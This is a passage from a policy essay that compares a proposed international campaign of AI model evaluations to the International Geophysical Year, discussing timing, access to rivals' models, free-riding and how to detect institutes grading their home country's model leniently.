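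But a company could pass this check and then test a weaker model than its best, or leave out an embarrassing result. Outsiders would need access to rule that out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Google DeepMind staff argued in 2023 that developers' own teams should do most capability testing, because outsiders would struggle with unfamiliar systems. They reply that international inspectors already check nuclear sites that are just as unfamiliar and much more heavily guarded. That is a fair answer to the technical point, but inspectors enter under agreements that governments have signed, and a voluntary campaign would have nothing comparable.

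Governments have some influence over the companies. The Center for American Progress describes a "de facto licensing system" that the Trump administration set up in 2026 without publishing its rules, and says OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. A government that can delay a release can probably also ask for a set of tests, but the administration may not want to, given its attitude to international bodies.

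A campaign that covered only downloadable models would examine China's best public models and leave out America's. Chinese officials might accept that in a first round, but they would have good reason to object if it went on for eighteen months. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster said that the United States should subject its own companies to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

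### A date without a solar maximum

The IGY's organisers could justify their timing by the solar maximum, and 1957 was also 25 years after the start of the second Polar Year, as Zwart notes. AI offers no similar reason to choose a particular date. Diplomacy might supply one, but diplomatic dates slip. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the White House announced that the next AI talks would take place "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote "in" November. It is still unclear whether the talks took place.

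A rule could set the pilot's start date instead, for example six months after the tenth institute signs. Nobody could then accuse a government of choosing the date to suit a forthcoming model, although a government could still delay the start by signing late.

Since there is no natural event to observe, AI may not need a campaign at all. An open-weight model doesn't change between March and September, so institutes could test it whenever they liked and compare results later. Lamont Cole made much the same complaint about the biologists' imitation of the IGY.

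Institutes would still have practical reasons to test at the same time. Tasks are more likely to leak the longer they circulate. An institute that tests late may have seen the others' results, and its staff may look harder for mistakes in their own figure if it differs from the rest. Closed models, if companies ever submitted them, can change within days without a change of name. These reasons are weaker than the geophysicists' need to record the same magnetic storm, but they would justify having all institutes run each round in the same month. A fixed end date would also make it easier for governments to commit.

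### Testing without a rival's permission

Geophysicists needed stations on their rivals' territory. CAISI, by contrast, can download Kimi K3 without asking anyone, and a laboratory in Shanghai can do the same with gpt-oss, so neither has an obvious reason to share its results.

An institute working alone cannot find its own systematic errors. It can run a test a thousand times and never learn that its results differ from everyone else's by five points. When American analysts overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests, more recordings of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

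A government has to want that correction, though. If a Chinese institute had repeated CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and found the same weaknesses, the finding would have been far more persuasive abroad, but a different result would have made the American announcement embarrassing. Officials in Washington or Beijing who mainly want a good headline may prefer not to take that risk.

The IGY gave both superpowers data they could not have obtained alone. This design would give the two countries only a check on data they already have, which is worth much less. It would not justify anything on the scale of the IGY, whose American research grants alone came to around $500 million in today's money. It might justify a few people at each institute for a year and a half, particularly as each country would share only models that the other can already download.

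### Joining to learn and not to share

An institute could sign up, study everyone else's methods and results, and contribute little. CSAGI's only remedy for this was to count what each committee sent. An AI campaign could do slightly better. Before each round closed, every institute would publish a digital fingerprint of its results file, so that nobody could change the results later without being noticed. The organisers would then send the full results only to institutes that had submitted their own, and the others would have to wait for the published summary.

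Participants would also have less to steal than in most joint work on AI, because both models are already public and the tasks concern everyday misuse. The most valuable things they could learn are elicitation techniques, and the protocol could require everyone to use the same ones.

A participant might also submit biased results. An institute could grade its own country's model slightly more leniently, case by case, without making anything up. Having another institute rerun a random sample would expose made-up transcripts but would be less likely to reveal a bias of a few points.

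Favouritism towards the home side's model would be easier to detect in the gap between gpt-oss and Kimi K3 at each institute than in the American and Chinese averages. With two institutes on each side and a τ of 5 points, the averages could differ by about 12 points in one round by chance. They could still differ by more than 10 after all four rounds, because a strict institute stays strict. But an institute that is strict with both models lowers both scores, so the gap stays about the same. If the Chinese institutes keep finding a smaller American lead than the American institutes do, somebody is probably favouring the home side. Over four rounds this comparison would have a margin of about ±5.5 points, so it could catch a large bias but would miss a small one. The six institutes from other countries would help to show which side was responsible.

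The remaining danger is that a government withdraws, as Beijing did two days before the IGY began. If two of the ten institutes left, the standard error of the average would rise only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. But if those two were the Chinese institutes, the campaign would become another joint exercise among mostly friendly countries, which the Network can already run.
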